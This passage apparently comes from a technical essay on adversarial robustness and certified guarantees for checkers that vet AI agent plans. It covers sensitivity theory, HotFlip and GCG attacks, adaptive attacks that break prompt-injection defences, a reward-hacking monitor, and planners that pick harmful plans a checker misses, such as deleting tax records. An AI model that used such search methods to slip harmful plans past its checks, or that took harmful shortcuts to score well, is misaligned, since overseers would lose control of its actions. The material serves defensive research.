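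A group's contribution is the variance of those labels, with yes as +1 and no as −1. If a share p of the replacements gets one label and the rest get the other, the variance is 4p(1 − p). It is 1 when the labels split evenly, 0.36 when one replacement in ten differs, and 0 when none does. The block sensitivity of the sentence is the largest total contribution from any division into non-overlapping groups.

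A sentence of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to test, so Hahn and colleagues tested only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger segments. Their figures are therefore lower bounds. On 20 film-review sentences short enough for a full search, the restricted search gave an average of 1.35 and the full search gave 1.59.

In simple text classification, most inputs scored below 3. The review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93 because only one group of words could change its label. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88, with three separate places where a change could make it negative. Tasks that require reasoning scored higher. In RTE, which asks whether one passage implies another, one example had five separate places where a change could alter the answer. Replacing "Apple" with "Google" in a claim about where Steve Jobs worked changed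 the answer.

In simple text classification, sensitivity rose with length only up to very short sentences, since long reviews repeat their opinion, but in the reasoning tasks it kept rising. Older models also tended to do worse on more sensitive tasks. Across tasks, the correlation between sensitivity and a model's improvement over always guessing the most common answer was −0.71 for a model that averages word embeddings, −0.82 for an LSTM (an older type of network that processes words in order), and −0.05 for RoBERTa.

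High sensitivity scores could reflect mistakes by RoBERTa instead of real changes in the correct label, so Hahn and colleagues asked people to label the replacements for 60 film-review sentences and 30 RTE items. Sensitivities based on human labels correlated with the automatic ones at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for RTE. The human values for RTE were lower, as expected if RoBERTa made some mistakes (it matched the most common human label on 72% of RTE texts), but RTE was still clearly more sensitive than the reviews. In a second test, 30 people rewrote separate parts of a text so that each rewrite alone would reverse the label. They changed more parts in texts with higher estimated sensitivity, and text length made no significant difference.

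Changing one phrase in many ordinary sentences changes the correct answer. An accurate classifier must have a decision boundary close to these sentences, so being close to the boundary is not in itself a weakness. An attacker needs a place where the classifier's boundary differs from the true one, and sensitivity doesn't show how far away that is.

### Do transformers ignore single tokens?

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, combines its inputs through *attention*. Each position takes a weighted average of the values at all n positions. If the scores that determine the weights are bounded, each weight is at most a constant times 1/n. Changing any one token, except the one at the position where the model produces its answer, then moves the final score by at most c/n for some constant c.

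The same reasoning limits block sensitivity. Changing a group that contains a share q of the tokens moves the score by at most cq, so the group contributes at most (cq)². The shares add up to 1, so the contributions add up to at most c², however long the text is. Hahn and colleagues state the general result that the sensitivity of transformers stays bounded as inputs get longer, and credit it to a 2020 proof by Hahn.

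The result limits how much one edit can change the score, but a small change in score can still flip the verdict. If a network averages n bits, each +1 or −1, flipping one bit changes its score by only 2/n. But a checker that accepts when the average is positive computes majority, whose average sensitivity grows with √n. On short inputs, the limit on the score may also be too loose to be useful. If c is 10, one changed step in a 20-step plan can change the score by 0.5.

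Real transformers also break the assumptions. They learn the first-bit rule easily, although the c/n limit suggests that this should be hard. Layer normalisation is one way around the limit, because it divides a network's internal values by their spread and so magnifies small differences. Chiang and Cholak used it in 2022 to build a transformer that computes parity, but they couldn't train one to learn that solution.

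Hahn and Rofin explain why training fails. If a rule's average sensitivity grows faster than √n, apart from a logarithmic factor, the network needs ever larger weights or ever more magnification as inputs get longer. Parity exceeds this threshold, but majority and the first-bit rule don't. They also prove that, on sufficiently long inputs, tiny random changes to the weights of a network that computes parity would substantially change its answers on average. Such a solution is isolated, so training is unlikely to find it.

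In tests on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the damage from small random weight changes grew with length for parity and hardly at all for the other rules. Writing down intermediate results removes the problem, because each update to the running parity depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With this method, small weight changes did little damage even at around 300 bits.

Hahn and Rofin's results apply as input length goes to infinity, and they leave open how tight the limits are at finite lengths. The results also cover only encoders, in which every position can use information from every other. Most chatbots are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

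Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, so one layer can't compute parity. It also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity without layer normalisation and works as either an encoder or a decoder. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves an upper bound on sensitivity and constructs a decoder that reaches it up to a constant factor.

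*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights have essentially no chance of computing a rule under which every input is one flip from the boundary. The first-bit rule is one of these, so the theory predicts that transformers can't effectively learn it, but in the paper's experiments they did learn it at practical input lengths.

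A checker can therefore learn to rely on one decisive token, and it has to if that token names the folder to be deleted. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies a path-finding task designed so that changing the one token that names the destination changes the entire correct output. It also cites a 2025 study by Vasudeva and colleagues in which lower sensitivity correlated with better robustness across models, but this doesn't rule out a single vulnerable token.

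### Does random noise reveal the nearest error?

For images, there is a cheap way to estimate the distance to an error without searching for one. Add random noise to an image many times and count how often the classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) connects the two quantities. Suppose the noise adds an independent bell-curve value with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and the errors lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and it also has standard deviation σ. The error rate is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), so

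d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of the noisy copies are errors, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise is much longer than that, because its length grows with √n. For a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 coordinates and σ = 0.1, typical noise has a length of about 5.5, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. At an error rate of one in a billion, the nearest error is still only 0.60 away.

The formula can fail for a single image if the boundary is curved. For example, if all the errors lie outside a large ball centred on the image, 1% of the noisy copies can be errors even though the nearest error is about as far from the image as a typical noisy copy. But the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape, and it implies that if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error.

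Counting mistakes on ordinary images can't replace testing with noise. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that, on a controlled visual task, ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors. Training on noise had a similar effect, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that noise-trained CIFAR-10 models still made many errors around most test images.

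For plans, the natural equivalent is to replace steps at random. Take a 20-step plan and 50 possible commands, and replace each step with probability 10% by a random different command. Now compare two checkers:

- The first errs whenever step 14 becomes one particular command. The noise produces that command with probability 0.1/49, or 0.20%.
- The second errs whenever at least seven steps have changed, which happens with probability 0.24%.

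The two checkers have almost the same error rate, but the nearest error is one edit away for the first and seven edits away for the second. Image noise has a small component in every direction, including towards a flat boundary. Random replacement either produces the decisive command or doesn't, and a larger vocabulary makes producing it less likely. The second checker has the closest thing to a flat boundary that a plan allows, because its errors depend on how many steps change.

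The concentration bound for independent steps still applies to the noisy plans, but it is too weak to help at 20 steps. Conversely, a low enough error rate can rule out nearby errors, but sampling is an inefficient way to establish that the rate is that low. The 20-step plan has 980 one-step variants and 456,190 two-step variants, so a computer could test them all. A 1,000-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 50 million one-token variants and more than 10¹⁵ two-token variants.

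Robustness also depends on how the training noise is generated. Steger and colleagues trained models on random tokenisations generated by an existing method, StochasTok, which produces some splits of a word more often than others and never produces some at all. These models performed well on random tokenisations, but much worse on the worst-case ones than models trained on evenly sampled tokenisations.

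### Interval bounds for synonym sets

A certificate proves that no edit of a stated kind changes a classifier's output. The simplest kind for text covers swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. Suppose a checker accepts a note when its word scores add up to more than 0. In "The folder is safe to delete", "safe" scores 3, and its permitted synonyms "secure" and "fine" score 2 and 1. "Delete" scores 0, and its synonyms "remove" and "erase" score 0.2 and −0.5. If the other words add nothing, the lowest possible total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the checker accepts all nine versions of the note. The proof needs only six word scores. For the 20-word sentence with five options per word, 100 scores would cover all 95 trillion versions.

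*Interval bound propagation* carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer of a neural network, because the network does more than add up word scores. It starts with the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. To compute a unit's lower limit, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. If the lower limit of the final score is above 0, no combination of synonyms can change the verdict.

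The method is conservative because the box also contains points that match no word. Suppose two synonyms have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the coordinates minus 0.5. Both words score 0.5, but the box includes (0, 0), which scores −0.5. The method then gives no certificate even though no attack exists. The bounds can also loosen further from layer to layer.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reduced the slack in the interval bound by including the bound in training. The resulting film-review classifiers were 75% accurate under word-substitution attacks, compared with 8% for normally trained ones.

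### Certificates from random deletion

*Randomised smoothing* runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. It works with any classifier and needs no access to its weights. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to discrete inputs by altering coordinates at random, which gives certificates against substitutions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes elements at random instead, so its certificates also cover insertions and deletions.

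The argument for deletion is short. Delete each step of a plan x independently with probability p, let the classifier judge what is left, and accept x if most of the shortened copies pass. Let q be the share that pass, and suppose that k edits turn x into x′. Now shorten both plans together, using the same random choice for each step they share and for each step and its replacement. With probability pᵏ, the deletions remove everything the edits touched. The two shortened plans are then identical, and the classifier gives both the same verdict. The share of passing copies can therefore differ between x and x′ by at most 1 − pᵏ, and x′ still wins the vote if

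q − (1 − pᵏ) > 1/2.

The certified radius is the largest whole number k for which pᵏ > 3/2 − q. In practice, q is estimated from a sample of shortened copies, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence.

| Probability of deleting each step | Steps left of 1,000 | Radius if 80% of copies pass | Radius if 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 99% | 10 | 35 | 66 |
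| 99.5% | 5 | 71 | 134 |

A large radius requires the classifier to classify a plan from very few of its steps. Even if every copy passes, the deletion probability p must exceed 0.5^(1/k) for a radius of k. *RS-Del* reports a certified accuracy of 91% for a malware detector at a radius of 128 bytes. By this formula, that radius requires deleting more than 99.4% of the bytes. This can work for malware if suspicious code is spread throughout a large file.

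Deletion-based smoothing can't work for a 20-step plan with one decisive step. At a 90% deletion rate, the classifier receives two steps on average, and the decisive step is missing from nine copies out of ten. If that step deletes the tax records, most copies look harmless, so the majority vote classifies the plan as harmless. Smoothing is robust when the verdict depends on evidence that appears in many places, and a single dangerous command doesn't provide that.

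### Comparing how far two text encoders move

Certificates can also use a distance between embeddings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse an attacker who paraphrases a text to mislead a classifier. A proxy encoder measures whether the paraphrase stays close to the original in meaning. The attacker wants a paraphrase that barely moves the proxy's embedding but greatly moves the embedding from the classifier's own encoder.

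Text changes in jumps, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari approximate paraphrasing near a given text by a short vector u of continuous changes. To a first approximation, the squared movement is uᵀBu for the proxy and uᵀAu for the classifier, where the matrices A and B describe how strongly each encoder responds to each direction. The *attackability index* is the largest ratio between the two:

λ* = max over u of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu).

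λ* is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, meaning the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a non-zero solution u. Suppose there are two independent directions of change. A step in the first moves the proxy's embedding by 0.1 and the classifier's by 2, while a step in the second moves them by 1 and 3. The ratios of squared movement, classifier to proxy, are 400 and 9, so λ* is 400. With a proxy budget η of 0.1, the attacker can move the classifier's embedding by up to η√λ* = 2.

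If the text is further than η√λ* from the classifier's boundary, no paraphrase within the budget changes the prediction, as far as the approximation holds. This certificate is conservative because the largest movement may be parallel to the boundary. A tighter version replaces λ* with Σ to measure only movement towards the boundary.

The paper tests these quantities on FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, using 190 sentences that it labelled correctly. The index λ* was typically about 110 times Σ when the local changes were mixtures of tokens, and about 30 times Σ when they were generated paraphrases. Bounds based on λ* alone were therefore almost useless. The distance to the boundary divided by √Σ was more informative. It separated the sentences that some paraphrase flipped from the rest with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

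The approximation was much less reliable for predicting how many attacks would succeed. In the paraphrase test, it predicted that about 97% of sentences could be flipped at the largest budgets, but the generated paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, flipped only about 39%. Some of the gap comes from the approximation and some from the small number of candidates, since a failed search rules out only the paraphrases that were tested.

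In the token test, the approximation tracked the classifier's movement up to a budget of about 0.03, but in the paraphrase test, no generated paraphrase came within about 0.25 of its original. This suggests that the approximation works best at distances too short for any real paraphrase, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different local models. The certificate also depends on the proxy. If the proxy gives "safe" and "not safe" similar embeddings, the budget includes a change that reverses the correct answer.

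### What is a certificate worth if one edit can change the truth?

If the checker is certified to a radius of even one edit around the safe disk-space plan, it must also accept the plan that deletes the tax records. A larger radius adds more plans that it may be wrong to accept.

A certificate on a rejected plan is more useful. If the checker rejects the plan that deletes the tax records, and the certificate has a radius of k, an attacker can't get that plan accepted by changing up to k steps. However, the checker also rejects harmless plans within k edits, including the original one. A company may accept this if it can ask a person to review rejected plans. The guarantee still doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the plan completely, or an agent that writes a different harmful plan from scratch.

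A checker can classify every safe and harmful plan correctly with a certified radius of k only if every safe plan is at least 2k + 1 edits from every harmful one. If a safe plan and a harmful plan were only 2k edits apart, a plan halfway between them would be within k edits of both, so the checker would have to both accept and reject it. When a safe plan is one edit from a harmful one, a checker that classifies both correctly has a radius of 0 at each.

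A certificate can avoid this conflict by covering only a list of edits that don't change the correct verdict. The checker could then give the same verdict after any number of those edits and still react to a single changed folder name, but the certificate would be only as reliable as the list.

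## What do attacks on language models show about searching a discrete space?

Most classifiers have no certificate, so researchers judge their robustness by attacking them. An attack can fail because no bad input exists within the attacker's budget or because the search missed one. The difference seldom matters for images, where algorithms that follow the gradient find adversarial examples reliably and with little compute, but it matters a great deal for text. Polynomial-time attacks exist in theory, but they rely on generating huge numbers of completions, and most early attacks on real text models tried to follow the gradient instead.

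### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose an attacker wants to change one token of a 1,000-token text to raise the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the correct answer becomes less probable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50 million possible swaps, and testing each one requires a separate run of the classifier. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every swap from one run of the classifier and one gradient computation.

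A neural network turns each token into an embedding and does all its later calculations on embeddings. Let e_a be the embedding of the current token a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the embedding rises. Replacing a with another token b changes the embedding by e_b − e_a, so the loss changes by about

g · (e_b − e_a).

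The attacker computes this for every position and every possible b, then picks the largest value. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula for one-hot inputs (lists with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all others), but the chain rule gives the form above. The image attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the same linear reasoning, but an image attacker can choose any small change, while a text attacker has to choose from the differences between existing embeddings.

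Those gaps can be wide, and a gradient describes the loss only close to the current point. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate z, the current token is at z = 0, and moving to z changes the loss by 2z − z². The slope at 0 is 2, so the gradient estimate of the change is 2z.

| Step in z | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0199 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
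| 3 | 6 | −3 |

An image attacker can take a step of 0.01, for which the estimate is almost exact. If the only other tokens are at 0.5 and 3, a text attacker who trusts the estimate will pick the token at 3, which lowers the loss and makes the attack worse. The error in this example grows with the square of the step, so halving the step would cut the error to a quarter. The text attacker can't do this because there is no token halfway.

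A one-character edit can greatly change a model's internal representation of a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. Changing "local" to "loral" moved the classifier's representation of the word so far that its nearest neighbour became "moral".

### Why candidates need testing

An attack that changes several characters can correct some of the error by recomputing the gradient between changes. HotFlip keeps the ten most promising partial attacks, makes a flip in each, and computes a new gradient before choosing the next flip. When allowed to change at most 10% of an article's characters, it made the news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of articles. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it needed to change 4.2% of characters on average. The typical human reader's accuracy fell from 87.5%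 to 85.7% on the altered articles, so most of the edits left the correct label unchanged.

Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other rules, one or two swaps fooled a review classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The most likely reason is that few allowed swaps could fool the classifier, but a search that relies on estimates can't confirm this.

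Later attacks use the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one to compute the actual loss and keep the best. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure in tools that check whether a suspect model is a copy of another. It adds that such a search struggles to reach even a local optimum, meaning a text that no single swap would improve.

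The testing takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, an attack published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2023, optimises a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, with 512 model runs per step, or 256,000 runs in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes and a million possible single-token swaps at each step, of which the attack tests about one in 2,000.

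Short plans have few one-step variants. A 20-step plan with 50 possible commands per step has 980, and an attacker who can run the checker on all of them doesn't need a gradient.

### Searches that missed known solutions

In 2023, the leading text attacks rarely worked on chat models trained to avoid harmful replies. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two of them, ARCA and GBDA, on one such model, Vicuna, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation to make the model output a particular toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. These low rates might reflect weak attacks rather than a robust model.

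To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that were certain to have a solution. They used GPT-2, a small older model with no refusal training. They first looked for texts that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", whatever came earlier. Then they put up to a million token sequences in front of such a text and looked for a rare one that produced a different continuation. They chose continuations that occurred about once in a million tries. Each attack then had to find its own sequence of 2 to 20 tokens that produced the same continuation.

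| Method | Solved with the same number of tokens as the known solution | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because it was used to find the solutions. ARCA missed almost nine in ten of them and still failed most of the tests when given ten times as many tokens. The failed attacks on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was robust. Brute force required too much computation to repeat on larger models, but Carlini and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is the easier target, so methods that fail on it are unlikely to be a fair test of a model trained to refuse.

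They then attacked multimodal models, which convert a picture into a series of vectors and feed them to the language model alongside the word embeddings. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient back to the pixels and adjust each one slightly. The standard image attack produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four models tested. Although the changes could be any size, their average L2 norm was only 0.86 to 3.91, depending on the model.

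Some of these multimodal models contained Vicuna, the language model that the text attacks had barely affected. The image attacks prove that harmful inputs exist among the vectors a language model can receive, most of which don't correspond to any word. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search methods would find harmful text inputs too.

### Rounding an embedding to a real token

An obvious way to attack text is to optimise an embedding freely, as if it were an image, and then replace the result with the nearest real token. With images, the corresponding last step is rounding, which has little effect on the attack. An 8-bit file stores each pixel in steps of 1/255, so rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510, a sixteenth of the usual budget of 8/255.

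With text, rounding an optimised embedding to the nearest token can destroy the attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single embedding to stop reasoning models from ever reaching an answer. When they added it to 50 school-level mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason step by step ran to the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

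They tried to make the embedding more robust by adding random noise during the optimisation. The search still found a working embedding when the noise had ten times the spread of the model's real embeddings, but rounding stopped that one working too. They also tried rounding every 300 steps to keep the search close to real tokens. The loss jumped at each rounding and recovered before the next, but the jumps didn't get smaller. Measuring "nearest" in other ways made no difference. In the end they wrote the embedding into the model itself, under a token of their choice, which works only for an attacker who supplies the model.

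Counting the available points helps explain the failure. One small language model represents each token with 512 16-bit numbers, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² different vectors. Its vocabulary uses about 50,000 of them, or fewer than 2¹⁶. A working vector can therefore sit in a fairly large neighbourhood of other working vectors that contains no tokens.

These results don't rule out a sequence of real tokens that would trap the model. Such a sequence could lie far from any vector the optimiser visits, in which case the continuous solution wouldn't help find it.

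The gap also affects defences. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared two ways of training their news classifier to resist attack. HotFlip's success rate was 98% against the ordinary classifier, 87% after training with noise in the embeddings, and 69% after training on real character flips.

### Counting bits of control

Whether adversarial examples exist may depend on how many input dimensions the attacker can change relative to the number of possible outputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers and chooses among 10 classes. With so many dimensions and so few classes, regions belonging to every class can lie close to a typical image. If there were far more classes than dimensions, most classes would have no region nearby. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposes the mismatch between many input dimensions and few outputs as a main cause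 of adversarial examples.

Language models are a convenient place to test the idea, because an experimenter can adjust both sides. Forcing a model to produce t particular tokens means selecting one output from Vᵗ, where V is the size of the vocabulary. On the input side, Fort changed the model's activations, the vectors it computes with, just after it had turned the tokens into embeddings. If the attacker controls the activations of a tokens, the hypothesis predicts that the longest output the attacker can force is

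t_max = κ · a,

where κ is a constant for each model. The measurements fitted a straight line well. (t_max is the length at which half of the attacks succeed.) For the 70-million-parameter model in the Pythia family, κ was 24.2, so changing one token's activations could dictate about 24 tokens of output. For the 1.4-billion-parameter version it was about 128.

To compare models, Fort converts both sides to bits. A token's activations have d numbers of p bits each, and one output token takes log₂V bits to specify. The number of input bits per output bit is therefore

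χ = d · p / (κ · log₂V).

For the smallest Pythia model this is 512 × 16 / (24.2 × 15.6), or 21.7. Fort puts the range for the five Pythia models at about 16 to 25 bits, although the lowest individual estimate is 15.0. The range is narrow for models whose sizes differ by a factor of 40, but the figure for Microsoft's Phi-1, which is from another family, was 49 bits.

Fort then attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing real tokens.

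| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Replacing tokens | Changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits per attacked token | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Attacked tokens per output token | about 8 | about 1/24 |
| Input bits per output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Changing activations is about 200 times as powerful per token as changing the tokens themselves, but per bit the two attacks are within a factor of 2.6 of each other, with token changes stronger. Fort finds this unsurprising, since the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. The model may also not use all 16 bits of each number in an activation. If it effectively used about 6, the two attacks would be equally strong per bit.

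The agreement supports the hypothesis, but the experiment measures only what one search found. The token attack went through the positions in order, tried every word in the vocabulary at each, and never revised a choice. A better search might need fewer tokens. If it needed only four per output token, the difference per bit would grow from 2.6 to about 5. The activation attack also had no limit on the size of its changes, so its figures describe how much an attacker can control but not how small a perturbation can be.

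A checker that accepts or rejects plans outputs one bit. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, an attacker could flip the verdict with less than one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, or about one and a half steps chosen from 50 commands. The 8.3 figure comes from a small language model that had to produce random tokens, so applying it to a plan checker is a large extrapolation. An attacker who wants a harmful plan accepted also has to keep it harmful, which rules out many of the changes included in the count.

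### What stronger attacks achieved

The conjecture about text attacks held up. Nasr and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that succeed against undefended models or weak defences. Developers responded with defences, and many papers reported that almost no attacks got through. These papers usually tested defences with a static set of old attack texts or a general-purpose search that used little computing power. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence first and designs an attack specifically for it.

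Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in this way in 2025. The original papers mostly reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Several of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. Two of these change only the prompt, one by marking the trusted text with special symbols and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

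The most dependable methods worked directly with text instead of adapting the image attack. Nasr and colleagues regard gradient methods for text as still unreliable, although one succeeded 96% of the time against a defence based on an optimised prompt. Among the methods they recommend instead, one uses a language model to propose changes to a pool of candidates and an algorithm to keep the best. In another, a language model learns from the scores of its earlier attempts. Both can rewrite a whole passage at once instead of swapping one token at a time. People did even better, succeeding in every scenario they tried, whereas simple algorithms beat any human at attacking image classifiers.

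A higher percentage for one defence doesn't mean it is weaker than another, because each came with its own benchmark. The attackers also had as much computing power as they wanted, because the purpose was to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. A company might still value a defence that makes each attack require that much computation.

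Rando and colleagues are equally pessimistic about automated search in the version of their position paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They describe discrete optimisation against language models as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say that human experts still find many of the best attacks. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They also warn that success rates can be overstated. Researchers often use another language model to judge the replies, and many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

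Monitors that read records of an agent's work may also rely on the wrong evidence. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) built a monitor to catch agents that cheat on how a task is scored. Its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.62 when they removed the agent's written reasoning but kept its commands.

### A limit on length

Many attacks on language models leave the original request unchanged and add text before or after it. The budget is the number of added tokens, such as the 20 in a GCG suffix or the 30 that Carlini's team allowed in their chat tests. Adding 20 tokens produces an edit distance of 20, but researchers don't use that distance to argue that the correct answer is unchanged, as they do with a faintly altered photograph. The attacker can choose any tokens within the budget, and researchers judge the attack by how the model responds.

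An attacker who writes the whole prompt has no original to stay close to. The image attacks on multimodal models had no original either, since each started from random noise. Carlini and colleagues reported the size of the changes only to show how easy the attacks were. Rando and colleagues point out that attacks and defences would be easier to compare if researchers agreed on a standard limit, such as a prefix of fixed length. Most researchers have preferred to study attackers without limits because real attackers don't have to obey any.

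Suppose an intruder can write to a log file that an agent reads before cleaning up a company's server. The intruder can add as much text as the agent will read, and the text doesn't need to resemble earlier entries. The attack succeeds if the agent deletes the company's tax records.

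## Does a planner face the same geometry as an image attacker?

An intruder who plants text in a log file wants the agent to do damage, but the agent itself may have no such aim. When it cleans the company's server, it looks for a plan that frees disk space and passes the checker's test. But a planner compares many candidates and keeps the best, much as an attack does, so it could settle on a harmful plan that the checker wrongly accepts even though nobody is trying to fool the checker.

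### Three ways to reach an error

Let E be the set of harmful plans that the checker accepts. This is the dangerous part of the error region, because wrongly rejecting a safe plan destroys nothing. A plan from E can end up running on the server in three ways:

- *Random draw.* Someone draws a plan at random from a distribution μ. It is in E with probability μ(E).
- *Attack from a starting plan.* An attacker starts with a plan x and may make up to b edits. The attack can succeed if some plan in E is within b edits of x.
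- *Planning.* A planner gives every plan p a score s(p) and runs the accepted plan with the highest score. It runs a plan from E if the best plan in E outscores every safe plan that the checker accepts.

Writing d for the distance in edits, the attacker's condition is

min d(x, p) ≤ b, over all p in E,

and the planner's condition is

max s(p) over E > max s(p) over accepted safe plans.

The planner's condition contains no distance, no starting plan and no budget. If the planner can't examine every plan, the same condition applies to the plans it does examine.

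An error can be far from almost every plan and still be the one a planner chooses. Suppose E contains a single 20-step plan, and each step has 50 possible commands. A random draw hits that plan about once in 10³⁴ tries, and an attacker who starts from a typical plan must change 19 or 20 steps to reach it. But a planner that could examine every plan and pick the one that frees the most space would choose the plan in E if it freed just one gigabyte more than the best safe plan.

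The reverse can happen too. Suppose the checker overlooks one harmful command, which erases the server's settings and frees no space. Every safe plan is then one edit from E, because an attacker can put that command in any step. But the planner never chooses a plan containing the command if it can always use that step to free some space instead. The number of edits between typical plans and an error is therefore not enough to predict what a planner will do.

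### One missed plan in a million

Suppose a planner examines a million plans whose scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The checker judges every plan correctly except one harmful plan, which it accepts. If that plan's score is unrelated to its harmfulness, every plan is equally likely to score highest, and the planner picks the harmful one about once in a million searches.

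Now suppose that doing harm also helps with the task, so that the harmful plan gets a bonus β on top of its random score. The best of the other 999,999 plans typically scores about 4.9. The harmful plan wins with probability

P = ∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + β)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the share of the distribution below t. The integral runs over the harmful plan's random score z, and the power of Φ is the chance that all the other plans score lower than z + β.

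| Bonus for the harmful plan, in standard deviations | Chance that the planner picks it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 87% |

The checker misses one plan in a million in every row. The difference between rows comes entirely from the correlation between the score and the error.

Such a correlation is likely on the server. Records that the company must keep take up space, so deleting them frees space, and a planner without a checker would often delete them. A rule rarely needs enforcing if following it never lowers the planner's score. Other kinds of harm, such as erasing the settings, don't help with the task, so they have no bonus. To find out whether a checker is good enough for a planner, the company should measure how often it misses harmful plans that score well. Even if the checker rarely makes mistakes on random plans, a harmful plan could still pass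 and score highest.

### Errors in the score

A planner often has to estimate how good a plan is, and that estimate is correlated with its own error. Write the estimate as ŝ = s + ε, where s is the plan's true value and ε is the error. Suppose s and ε are independent standard normal variables. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of a million plans has an estimate of about 6.9. On average, half of that is true value and half is error. The option that looks best tends to be one whose value is overestimated, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse.

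A longer search still finds better plans despite this kind of error. The best-looking of ten random plans has an average true value of about 1.1, and the best-looking of a million has about 3.4. In both cases, the planner overestimates the value of the plan it picks.

Rare, large errors, by contrast, can make a longer search return a worse plan with a higher estimate. Suppose one plan in the million has an error of 12 and an otherwise ordinary true value. A search over ten random plans almost never includes that plan, so the average true value of the chosen plan is still about 1.1. A search over all million almost always chooses it, and the average falls to about 0.

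### Forbidding the best plan

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when developers catch a planner choosing a harmful plan, forbidding that plan often fails. Suppose a planner's criterion ranks X as the best plan, and the developers add a penalty P that they think excludes everything like X. The new best plan may be X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

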